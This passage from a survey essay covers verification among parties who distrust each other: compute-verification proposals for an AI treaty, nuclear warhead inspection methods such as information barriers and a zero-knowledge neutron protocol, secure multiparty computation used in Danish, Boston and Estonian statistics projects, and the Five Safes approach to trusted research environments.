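These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and they often depend on who is being watched. For instance, software has identified AI training jobs with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

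Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Some of the core methods on Ansari's list are already available, since inspectors can visit sites and governments restrict chipmaking equipment, but the deepest checks on what chips do still need research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop features for such checks and another 4 years to get them into enough chips. Work that began in 2026 would therefore finish between about 2031 and 2034. Imposing these features is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they are a strong argument for devices that can attach to existing chips, like those in two of Baker and colleagues' layers.

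MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verification mechanisms likewise warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It adds that evaluators still cannot fully measure what the most advanced models can do. An overseer could therefore confirm that a developer had run the required test on the right model and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

Some of the missing parts existed as prototypes by May 2026, when the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of the meeting, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with the small variations that make a model's answers hard to reproduce. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp, one of the RAND authors, discussed early measurements of chips' power use, which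 they hope to use to classify jobs without exposing secrets. Baker outlined a way to establish what a data centre is doing by testing what its memory contains, or by proving that its operators have erased that memory. This approach is attractive because it might not require replacing or modifying the hardware.

Much of the workshop concerned the narrower task of proving which version of a model is answering users. Participants considered this achievable with current methods, and developers have their own reasons to want it, such as detecting insider tampering. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Such a tool would help with the first of the overseer's four checks, but only for deployed models. The workshop account lists evidence about training, including how much computing power a developer used, as a direction for future research.

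Progress also depends on people who can turn separate experiments into a working system. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya describes a two-day meeting in Berkeley where researchers discussed a first usable product and how to bring it to companies and diplomats. Cankaya argues that the field had not agreed on which problems mattered most or who would work on them.

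### Guardrails on the overseer

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and centralise information and power. Their main safeguards are to leave small-scale computing alone, keep the raw material inside confidential systems, and let every party examine and restrict the monitoring devices. If a device could also be used to punish violations, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

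Chip licences are the clearest example of the danger. A body that can refuse to renew them can switch off another country's AI industry, even if that country has broken no rule. Ansari considers this political objection the main obstacle to remote off-switches. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the prover's own chips approve the licences and the overseer only monitors the requests. The overseer would learn that a cluster existed but could not disable it.

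How much an overseer learns also depends on who or what runs the tests. A fixed program can return a single yes or no, but its programmers must anticipate every form of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on odd results, but they see more of the prover's secrets when they do. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do this work, since their operators could erase what the systems had learned. Both sides would then have to trust the AI auditor, and a hidden flaw in it could affect every inspection.

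Limiting verification to large-scale computing will probably become harder as technology improves. If states keep the threshold fixed while ordinary chips get faster, verification will gradually reach universities, small companies and eventually consumer equipment. Baker and colleagues would raise the threshold as the frontier advances, which would keep oversight narrow. But better algorithms would then let more dangerous models fall below it, giving governments a reason to lower it again.

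## Inspecting nuclear warheads without learning their design

The sensors and network taps proposed for AI data centres would have to satisfy an inspector and a host who do not trust each other. Arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. In their case, the inspector needs to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, because a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. The host, the state that owns the warhead, cannot let the inspector look inside. The design is a military secret, and revealing it could break the host's duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons.

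Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided the problem by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to identify. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or the dismantling of warheads, would need a way to check the warheads themselves.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

The plutonium in a warhead emits gamma rays that reveal what kind of plutonium it is and roughly how much there is. Inspectors could use gamma-ray readings in two ways.

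With the attribute method, the two sides agree on properties that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. Its weakness, according to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012), is that the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go unnoticed. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms, the host could present an object with two kilograms of plutonium and keep the rest.

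With the template method, the inspector compares each object with a reference warhead that she accepts as genuine. The comparison makes it much harder to remove material and can distinguish one type of warhead from another, but somebody has to find a genuine reference.

Either way, the readings are secret. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only pass or fail.

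Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) around 2000. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes two computers in a welded steel case, separated by a steel plate. The "red" computer reads the gamma-ray detector and processes the secret data, while the "black" one runs the keypad and display. During a measurement, they can exchange only whole-number codes, sent as light through pinholes in the plate. The red computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 energy bands and compares them with a stored template. It confirms a match if a statistic called reduced chi-square is below 4. The average is about 1 when two readings differ only by random error.

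Britain and Norway developed an information barrier together, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The device checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, as it is in weapons-grade material. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests in 2012 on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. The two governments still call the device a research tool, because results from unknown objects outside the laboratory are harder to interpret.

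They also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. In December 2010, British staff played Torland at the Atomic Weapons Establishment and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't work out how material might leave the building unnoticed, how well their seals would hold or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy. The visit probably went worse than a cooperative one would have, because the hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help, though a real host could easily have the same instructions.

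### Who supplies the device

The host and the inspector both have to trust an information barrier. The host checks that it leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector checks that its results are true, which they call authentication.

If the inspector supplies the device, it may contain a hidden transmitter or memory. Even a device with neither can leak information. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of a short measuring time, which would suggest a strong radiation source.

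If the host supplies the device, the host could rig it to accept a dummy as a real warhead. Tolk warns that testing will not detect a "hidden switch" that makes the device work properly in tests but give false results in real inspections. The inspector cannot take the device apart after an inspection, because by then it has processed secret data.

The designers of TRIS decided that protecting secrets mattered more, so the host would supply the equipment. To reassure the inspector, they let her choose a key, which each computer uses to hash its software. She compares the hashes with those from an identical machine whose software she trusts. She can also scan the welds of the steel case for signs of drilling. The crystal patterns in the welds identify that particular case. The hash check resembles a secure enclave's attestation and has a similar weakness. A doctored chip that kept a copy of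 the trusted software could produce the right hash and then run different software.

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) suggests giving more attention to equipment supplied by the inspector. In its design, the inspector hands over a device that outputs only a pass or a fail. The host takes the measurement in the inspector's presence, inside a box that blocks radio signals, and commits to the result without revealing it, so the host cannot change it later. The host then keeps the device permanently and can test it, even destructively, before revealing the result. Once satisfied that the device works as claimed, the host reveals the result. However, a host that disliked the result could claim to have found a fault in the device and refuse to reveal it.

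Joint design reduces the problem because both sides know what every part and every line of code should be. Random selection then makes tampering risky. Suppose the host has checked ten identical devices. The inspector picks one for the inspection and takes the other nine to her own laboratory. If the host tampered with one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that she uses it in the inspection and a 9 in 10 chance that she takes it to her laboratory as evidence. If the host tampered with all ten, all nine devices she takes are evidence.

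The inspector has to make her choice before any of the devices measures a secret object, because the host would not let a device leave afterwards. The choice also helps only if her laboratory can recognise a hidden switch, which may be very hard in a modern processor. Tolk therefore recommends buying the parts anonymously, so that an adversary cannot alter them first. Philippe and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, even with such precautions, nobody had proved that both sides could trust an information barrier.

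### Measuring without recording the secret

In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston presented a method that never records the secret, so no device has to protect it. They had already described the steps in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013).

A generator fires fast neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts behind the warhead form a picture of its design, like an X-ray. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in place, so the tube keeps a running total without any electronics that someone could tamper with.

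The two sides first agree on a total, N_max, which is the count that a detector would record with nothing in the beam. Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, show simulations in which N_max is 5,000. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 3,200 bubbles to a detector in one position and 4,100 in another. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detectors to enough neutrons to make up the difference:

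1,800 (preload) + 3,200 (measurement) = 5,000

900 (preload) + 4,100 (measurement) = 5,000

The inspector finds about 5,000 bubbles wherever she looks, which she could have predicted without seeing the warhead.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal the secret either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so a count that averages 5,000 has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. If the host preloaded exactly 1,800 bubbles every time, only the other 3,200 would vary. The standard deviation would be √3,200, or about 57, and an inspector with enough readings could work out the 3,200 from it. The preload must therefore also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of 1,800. The two variances add up to 5,000, and the noise is the same in every position.

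If the host presents a fake that adds 3,500 bubbles in the first position, the total would be about 5,300, more than four standard deviations too high. Cheating also puts the host's own secrets at risk, because the uneven pattern may reveal something about the genuine design.

### Why the inspector chooses the detectors

The host could hide this fake by preloading 1,500 bubbles instead of 1,800. To prevent that, the inspector also measures the reference warhead. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one set to each object. The table shows the average readings in the first position.

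| Preloads | Reference warhead (adds 3,200) | Fake (adds 3,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 for both | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| 1,500 for both | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| 1,800 for the reference, 1,500 for the fake | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,500 for the reference, 1,800 for the fake | 4,700 | 5,300 |

The host's best strategy is to prepare one set of each kind and hope that the inspector matches them correctly. The chance of getting away with this is 1 in 2 the first time, but only 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, for five times in a row.

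With many warheads, the inspector needs fewer repetitions. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 warheads that the host claims are identical to a reference. The host prepares 26 sets of detectors, and the inspector assigns them at random. If one warhead is a fake, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of assigning it the set that the host prepared for it, so she catches the host 96 percent of the time.

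These odds assume that the test always detects a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate that with ten objects and a 10 percent chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host would escape detection 19 percent of the time. The inspector can lower that chance by repeating the test.

### The test with metal cubes

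In the 2016 paper, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues also report a physical test of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of a warhead and hid them under an aluminium hood. They placed seven detectors behind the cubes and compared five arrangements with the reference. For each arrangement they added up ten exposures, which gave an N_max of 1,191.

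| Arrangement | Chance that an identical object would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The method easily detected three of the four fakes. Whether it detects the fourth depends on how strict the inspector is. If she rejects any object with a result below 5 percent, she catches the fake, but she also rejects one in 20 genuine warheads and has to retest them. If she sets the limit at 1 percent, the fake passes. More bubbles would better distinguish this fake from a genuine warhead.

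This was easier than inspecting a warhead. The cubes contained no nuclear material, and the team tested them from one angle with neutrons of one energy. At that energy, uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, and uranium-238 undergo fission at similar rates. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had suggested adding lower-energy neutrons, which would make the test more sensitive to uranium-238 being substituted for uranium-235.

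Secrecy also depends on accurate preloads. In the test, a simplified calibration introduced errors of up to 2 percent. Any random error in the host's measurement of the reference also carries over into every preload based on it. An inspector who checked many identical warheads could average out the other noise and learn something from that error. The host can reduce this risk by measuring the reference for longer.

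### The reference warhead and other obstacles

The protocol shows only that objects match. If the reference is a fake and the other objects are copies of it, they all pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston would choose the reference at random from a site where the host keeps weapons ready for use. This is sensible, because a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on. But both sides would have to guard the chosen warhead all the way to the inspection site, and a retired type of warhead would no longer be on any missile. Other physical methods have the same problem. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that uses a secret filter to hide an object's composition but still compares the object with a genuine reference.

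Another objection is that the inspector cannot examine the preloaded detectors before the measurement, which the trade publication GlobalSpec says undermines the measurement's authenticity. Her random choice largely answers this, since a false preload helps the host only if she happens to pair it with the object it was made for. She can also take spare detectors home and, after the measurement, clear the bubbles from some of the used ones and retest them.

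If someone accidentally places a warhead slightly out of line, the totals will no longer be flat and may reveal part of the host's design. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them if they show nothing secret. The undeveloped film acts as a commitment, because the inspector can then develop it to confirm that nobody altered the detectors in the meantime.

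The protocol also cannot find warheads that the host never declared. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but leave it to other methods.

No treaty appears to have used the zero-knowledge protocol, and researchers are still developing information barriers. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), at Sandia, describe a third generation of TRIS that keeps the red and black computers. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents another successor, meant to give the inspector more confidence in the result.

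Cryptographers have also worked on the simpler problem of counting warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that tracks declared warheads using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state can show it is within a treaty's limits without disclosing sensitive operational details. The design combines hash functions, including a Russian standard one, so that neither side has to rely on the other's alone. An inspector would still have to check that each record corresponds to a real warhead.

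## Government and pay statistics from secure multiparty computation

Unlike an arms inspector, who needs an answer about each warhead, statisticians usually want a fact about thousands of people or companies, such as an average wage. But the organisations that hold the records may be unwilling to share them, or the law may forbid it. The usual solution is to let approved researchers analyse the combined records in a controlled facility, but somebody then has to hold those records. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets organisations compute the statistic without anybody holding the combined records in readable form. Farmers, employers and government departments have used MPC on real data since 2008.

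### Adding up salaries that nobody can see

The main technique is secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately. Suppose three people who earn 60, 75 and 90 (in thousands of dollars) want to know their total. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. The person who earns 60 picks two random numbers, 412 and 305, and then calculates a third, 343, so that the three add up to 1,060, which is 60 modulo 1,000. She sends one number to each of three servers. The other two do the same with their earnings.

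| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of 60 | 412 | 305 | 343 | 60 |
| Salary of 75 | 128 | 640 | 307 | 75 |
| Salary of 90 | 951 | 77 | 62 | 90 |
| Total that the server publishes | 491 | 22 | 712 | 225 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. The three results add up to 1,225, so the salaries total 225, and no server has seen a salary.

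If servers A and B collude, they learn two of the first person's pieces, 412 and 305, but her salary could still be anything because server C's piece could be any number. If all three collude, they can add up her row to get her salary. In other kinds of secret sharing, fewer servers need to collude to read the data. The Danish auction described below used Shamir's scheme, and any two of its three servers could have read every bid by colluding.

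This simple version also can't detect false numbers from servers or participants. If server C published 722 instead of 712, the total would come out as 235. Some protocols can detect a cheating server, with extra computation and communication, but the Danish, Boston and Estonian systems all relied on the servers to follow their instructions. A participant who earns 90 could also enter 190 and raise the total to 325. The servers can't spot the false salary because its pieces look as random as those of a true one.

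Addition is fast because each server works alone. To multiply two secret numbers, the servers must exchange messages, since the product depends on combinations of pieces that no single server holds. Checking which of two secret numbers is larger takes even more messages.

### A sugar beet auction and a pay survey

In Denmark, several thousand farmers grew sugar beet under contract for Danisco, the country's only processor. When the European Union cut its support for the crop, the contracts needed to move to the farmers who could use them most profitably. Danisco and the growers' association, DKS, wanted a national auction. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains why there was no suitable party to run it. Bids reveal how productive a farmer is, and Danisco could exploit that information when it renegotiated prices. But Danisco also administered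 the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so running the auction without Danisco was unacceptable too. Hiring a consultancy would have cost too much.

Danisco, DKS and the research project that built the system therefore each ran one server. Bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The servers added up the hidden bids and looked for the price at which supply met demand. They began in the middle of the range and revealed only whether demand exceeded supply there, then used the result to choose which half to search next. They needed about 12 comparisons to find the price. These comparisons revealed nothing beyond the final price, because anyone who knows that price can work out whether supply or demand was larger at every other price.

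The computation took place on 14 January 2008, with 1,229 bidders and about 9 million individual numbers. The auction transferred about 25,000 tons of production rights. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the computation, because they thought it inappropriate to compute anything beyond what they had told the participants. In tests on the same laptops with random bids, the computation took less than an hour and a half even with 3,000 bidders. Danisco and DKS were satisfied and soon ran the auction again. Three of the researchers co-founded Partisia, an MPC company.

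The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the city's pay gap from employers' own payrolls, but at first no outside organisation would risk holding the raw salary data. In *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe how Boston University computed the totals without holding that data. Each company enters its total pay, broken down by gender, ethnicity and job level, on a web page that looks like a spreadsheet. The company's browser adds a large random number to each figure. The university receives the disguised figures and the random numbers, which are encrypted so that only the council can read them. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the disguised figures gives the total for all the companies. The university and the council could read any company's figures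 if they colluded, so the companies rely on their promise not to.

The first three rounds took place in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Lapets and colleagues do not report a running time, but a system that only adds would need little time. The 2017 round covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, or about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. For every dollar white men earned, white women earned 75 cents, Asian women 71, black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The Boston Women's Workforce Council (2023) recalls its surprise that its early data showed a gender gap of 30 cents when the US Department of Labor's figure was 22.

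The council has continued to collect the data. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports a gender gap of 12 cents in 2025, down from 21 in 2023, and a racial gap of 31 cents, up from 27. The figures may not be directly comparable, because employers volunteer and the group may differ from one round to the next.

### Linking student records

Secret sharing can also link two databases about the same people. In Estonia, 43 percent of the students who enrolled in information technology courses between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of 2012. ITL, an association of technology companies and universities, suspected that employers were hiring students before they could graduate. Testing this required combining the education ministry's student records with the tax board's payment records, but tax secrecy law was an obstacle.

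*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes the study that followed. The ministry and the tax board each split their records into secret shares before the data left their premises. Three organisations hosted the servers: the state's information system authority, the finance ministry's computing centre and Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, the MPC software used in the study. Statisticians at the research centre CentAR sent queries and received only summary results.

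The study used 623,361 education records and 10,495,760 tax records. Preparing them for analysis took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computing. More than half of that time was spent adding up each person's payments for each month, which an ordinary database could do in minutes. A larger set of test data had taken only 60 hours in the laboratory, where the servers shared a fast local network.

The results only partly supported ITL's theory. Bachelor's students in technology worked no more than other students, but master's students in technology did work more. Most of the bachelor's students in technology were not working in the technology sector.

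CentAR also ran the study by the tax board's usual method, which leaves out anyone who shares their combination of characteristics with fewer than two others. This removed 10 to 30 percent of the sample, depending on the group, and made estimates of the number of working students off by 4 to 13 percent. Applying the same rule to the tax records would have removed 84 to 97 percent. *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017) also found substantial differences between the two sets of employment estimates. This is probably the best argument for MPC in official statistics, because the usual method removes people with unusual combinations of characteristics, who may matter most to a study of why students drop out. CentAR later used Sharemind to study pupils with special educational needs, according to Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR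 study*.

The US Department of Education tested MPC on figures it had already calculated. Its statistics centre publishes the average federal aid that undergraduates receive. To calculate this, the team behind the student aid study gives students' social security numbers to the team that runs the national loan database, which returns their financial records. Massive Data Institute's *A Federal Government Privacy-Preserving Technology Demonstration* reports a pilot in which the institute, part of Georgetown University, worked with the centre to reproduce part of the 2015–16 figures without that exchange. *Inter-Activity Sharing of Sensitive Data for Statistics via Secure Multi-party Computation*, the project's abstract, adds that no trusted third party saw the data either.

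One analyst with little background in programming or cryptography ran 123 experiments on two rented cloud machines. The experiments took 4.8 hours of processor time in total, and the averages agreed with the published report. The pilot showed that the method was accurate and affordable. It was a weaker test of whether MPC can protect organisations that distrust each other, because both databases belonged to one department and one analyst ran everything inside that department's network. The institute recommended further trials, including some between separate agencies.

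### What made the projects workable

The participants in Denmark, Boston and Estonia had good reasons not to pool their data but little reason to sabotage the result. Bogetoft and colleagues say that none of the three Danish parties seriously expected the others to attack the system. The parties mainly wanted to avoid responsibility for the bids. If one of them had stored the bids, they would have had to negotiate who could see the data and who was liable for a leak. MPC let them skip that negotiation. Bogetoft and colleagues argue that a secure hardware box would not have, because somebody would still have to install it, update it and back it up.

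The projects also kept the number of computing parties small, however many people supplied data. The Danish farmers and Boston employers could submit their figures once and go offline, while two or three organisations ran the computation. In Estonia, the organisations running the servers signed contracts that banned collusion and set a date for deleting the data. One of them was the finance ministry's computing centre, which was legally responsible for processing the tax data and could stop the study at any time by switching off its server.

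Everyone agreed on the question beforehand, so the data owners could judge what the answer would disclose. The arithmetic was also simple. The Boston system needed only addition, and Lapets and colleagues think this helped companies accept it because non-specialists could follow the explanation. The web page also helped because companies didn't have to install anything, and the university held training sessions before they entered their data.

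The law could have stopped the Estonian study, so Bogdanov and colleagues applied to the data protection inspectorate for permission to process personal data. After a long review, the inspectorate replied that they did not need permission, because a study that computed on secret shares and released only statistical summaries was not processing personal data. Legal researchers at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but said that each new study would need its own check. The ruling did not cover the ordinary list of student IDs that the education ministry sent to the tax board, under a separate contract, to avoid uploading every taxpayer's records.

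The tax board had its own requirements. The finance ministry's computing centre reviewed Sharemind's source code before agreeing to take part. Its staff judged the code well made but lacked the expertise to assess the cryptography, so they relied on other researchers having reviewed it.

### False inputs, small groups and frozen questions

MPC keeps inputs private but does not check that they are true. The Danish team designed a check that would reject impossible bids, such as a negative quantity, but left it out because of the cost. This was reasonable for an auction, where a farmer who enters a false bid may have to trade on it. The Estonian study used official records that existed before anyone planned the study. The Boston study had neither safeguard, but companies there gain little by lying because nobody will see their individual figures, so careless mistakes are probably the larger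 risk.

Careless mistakes are hard to fix when nobody can look at the data. Lapets and colleagues used the same platform in 2018 to measure how much nine large and mid-sized companies spent with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure was above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The same problem would arise in the salary example if someone entered 900 instead of 90, because the sum would be 1,035 and the servers would report it as 35. The team rebuilt all the secret shares with a higher limit, and learned only that the company's figure was above the old limit. They warn that it is often impossible to recover from a wrong submission.

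The Estonian statisticians could not see their data either. Their software treated missing income as unknown instead of zero, so most students appeared to have no income. Fixing this took about six days of computing. An analyst then ran the old version of the program by mistake, which added another eight days. A third error mixed up the codes for whether a student had graduated, but the resulting graphs looked plausible and nobody noticed until late in the study. The statisticians had corrected only some of the results when the hosts took the servers offline on the agreed date, so some graphs were left out of the final report.

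An overseer usually checks someone who has a motive to lie, so it cannot trust the inputs. A range check catches only absurd values. A stronger defence is to accept only figures that someone else has already signed, such as a payroll return filed with the tax office. Anyone who wanted to lie would then have to lie earlier, in that document, where false figures carry their own penalties.

A correct total can also reveal one contributor's data. If only one company in the Boston survey employed any Asian women as executives, a published total for that group would reveal what that company paid them. If two companies did, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. The organisers therefore have to withhold totals for small groups or add noise. Sharemind supported differential privacy, but the Estonian team left it off to keep the results as accurate as possible. The team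 instead restricted the output in other ways and limited the statisticians to the agreed study plan.

Agreeing on the question beforehand limits how far researchers can investigate an unexpected result. In Boston's 2025 round, men's average performance pay had fallen by 40 percent in two years. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who presented the results, said the data could not show why, and suggested that employers investigate. An analyst with the full payrolls could have started investigating immediately.

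Each of the four projects also depended heavily on one expert team, which sometimes weakened the division of trust. In Estonia, the computing centre at first compiled the software from the code it had reviewed, but Cybernetica later supplied the finished programs to all the hosts. A hidden fault in those programs could have undermined all three servers at once. Boston University ran the web server, so companies had to trust the university to send them a page that really disguised their figures. Outsiders can inspect the published code, but few companies would know how to check that their browser was running it.

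### Use in 2025 and 2026

MPC has spread slowly in official statistics. Its clearest advance has been in Massachusetts, where its use is expanding from a voluntary survey of Boston employers to mandatory wage reporting. A 2024 state law requires employers with at least 100 workers to submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University's platform to produce the public reports. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* says that reporting on pay gaps was still in progress in 2025. The voluntary survey has shrunk from 134 companies and 156,000 employees in 2021, according to Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*, to 101 organisations and 125,000 employees in 2025.

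Elsewhere in the United States, the work has mostly been limited to trials and advice. The Massive Data Institute helped the District of Columbia test a way of linking education and workforce data across state lines, but the test used mock datasets, according to the institute's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for State Education Agencies* (2026), a brief from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, explains MPC to state officials, but its worked use cases are for synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and federated learning (training a shared model without moving the underlying records).

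Low adoption of these tools is partly self-perpetuating because it leaves few successful examples for others to follow. The Massive Data Institute's *How State Education Systems Are Charting a New Data Privacy Frontier* reports that the institute surveyed 40 people who manage education data and found this lack of examples to be a major barrier to adoption. *PETs in Practice*, the Open Data Institute's case study of the Boston project, also notes that there are few cases to learn from.

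Organisational factors can also slow a project. America's DataHub reports that an internal reorganisation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs affected the timetable of a project involving the department, separately from the technical work. The project team advises finding the right officials early and asking partners which arrangements their legal rules would allow before proposing one.

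## Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

Statistical offices and health services were sharing confidential records years before the Danish sugar beet auction. They keep the records in a controlled facility, let approved researchers analyse them there, and check each result before it leaves. Such a facility may be called a trusted research environment, research data centre or safe haven. It needs no advanced cryptography, but everyone has to trust the organisation that runs it.

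### Five questions about access

In 2003, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) was setting up a laboratory where academics could analyse its confidential records. Discussions about access tended to tangle up law, ethics, computing and statistics, so ONS split them into separate questions. These grew into the Five Safes framework, which Desai, Ritchie and Welpton describe in *Five Safes* (2016):

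- **Safe projects:** Is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** Will the researchers use the data properly?
- **Safe settings:** Does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Safe data:** Could someone identify a person in the data?
- **Safe outputs:** Do the results reveal anything about an individual?

In the Five Safes, "safe" is a matter of degree, so an organisation can relax one control if it tightens another. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) compares the controls on three versions of the same dataset.

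| | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open data | None | None | None | None | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Licensed download | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | None | High: for example, little geographical detail |
| Controlled facility | High: human review | High: compulsory training | High: isolated system | High: staff review everything | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

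The Five Safes framework resembles Nissenbaum's account of privacy as appropriate information flow. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, match its five questions to her five parameters and find that no question covers the sender. The organisation that holds the data carries out the assessment and assumes it has the right to share them.

### From application to publication

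Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with diabetes are more likely to take antidepressants. She first explains the project's purpose, what data it needs and how it would benefit the public. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 created a system for accrediting projects, people, settings and outputs, overseen by the UK Statistics Authority. She must also take Safe Researcher Training, which is compulsory for users of the ONS facility and several others, according to Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook's *Teaching researchers about data protection law*.

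The training matters because most breaches by academics are mistakes. Desai and colleagues rank deliberate rule-breaking second, and say researchers do it because they find a rule inconvenient, not because they want to identify people. They knew of no statistical office that had prosecuted a researcher for misusing data, and report that researchers take the loss of access or funding more seriously than legal threats. Researchers also find ways around awkward rules. In one project, they had to destroy every copy of a file when they finished, including backups, so they uploaded it each morning and removed it each evening to avoid the overnight backup.

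Once accredited, the researcher analyses the records in a supervised room or through a remote connection that shows her the data without letting her download it. When she wants to take out a table, an output checker examines it. The checker may apply fixed rules, such as requiring every cell to count at least ten people. Such rules are easy to automate but ignore context. A table showing that all 12 diabetic patients at one surgery take antidepressants would pass this rule but still reveal each patient's prescription.

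Desai and colleagues therefore recommend treating the rules as a starting point for research outputs. A trained checker can then block a table that meets the rules or release one that doesn't. Desai and colleagues cite a finding that the first system of this kind cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable ones in Europe.

### Subtracting one table from another

The checker also has to consider tables that are already public. For example, another researcher might have published figures for diabetic patients aged 18 and over in one town, while the new table covers those aged 16 and over.

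| | Patients with diabetes | Take an antidepressant | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| New table: aged 16 and over | 412 | 37 | 375 |
| Published table: aged 18 and over | 411 | 36 | 375 |
| Difference: aged 16 or 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every count in the two tables is well above ten, so each table passes the output check on its own. Together they show that the town has one diabetic patient aged 16 or 17, who takes an antidepressant. A classmate who knows about the diabetes can therefore learn about the prescription.

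To prevent this, the checker treats the differences between overlapping tables as another table to check. If the minimum count is ten, she approves the new table only if each difference is zero or at least ten. The researcher could instead use the published age bands, or round every count to the nearest ten, so that both rows would be 410, 40 and 380.

This rule is hard to apply across a whole facility. A thousand released tables form 499,500 pairs to check, some disclosures require combining three or more tables, and other organisations publish figures that the checker may not know about. Differential privacy handles this better because its guarantee does not depend on what else a reader has seen.

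### OpenSAFELY

In most facilities, researchers can see individual records. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built during the COVID-19 pandemic, keeps them away from the records altogether. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two largest suppliers of patient record systems to Britain's National Health Service. OpenSAFELY treats records as identifiable even without names, because someone could find a celebrity's full medical history by searching for facts that are already public. A study proceeds as follows:

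1. The researcher applies to NHS England, which controls access. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs also review applications, according to Practice365's *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025).
2. She writes code that specifies the data she needs, and the software generates random dummy data with the same structure.
3. She develops her analysis on the dummy data until the code runs without errors.
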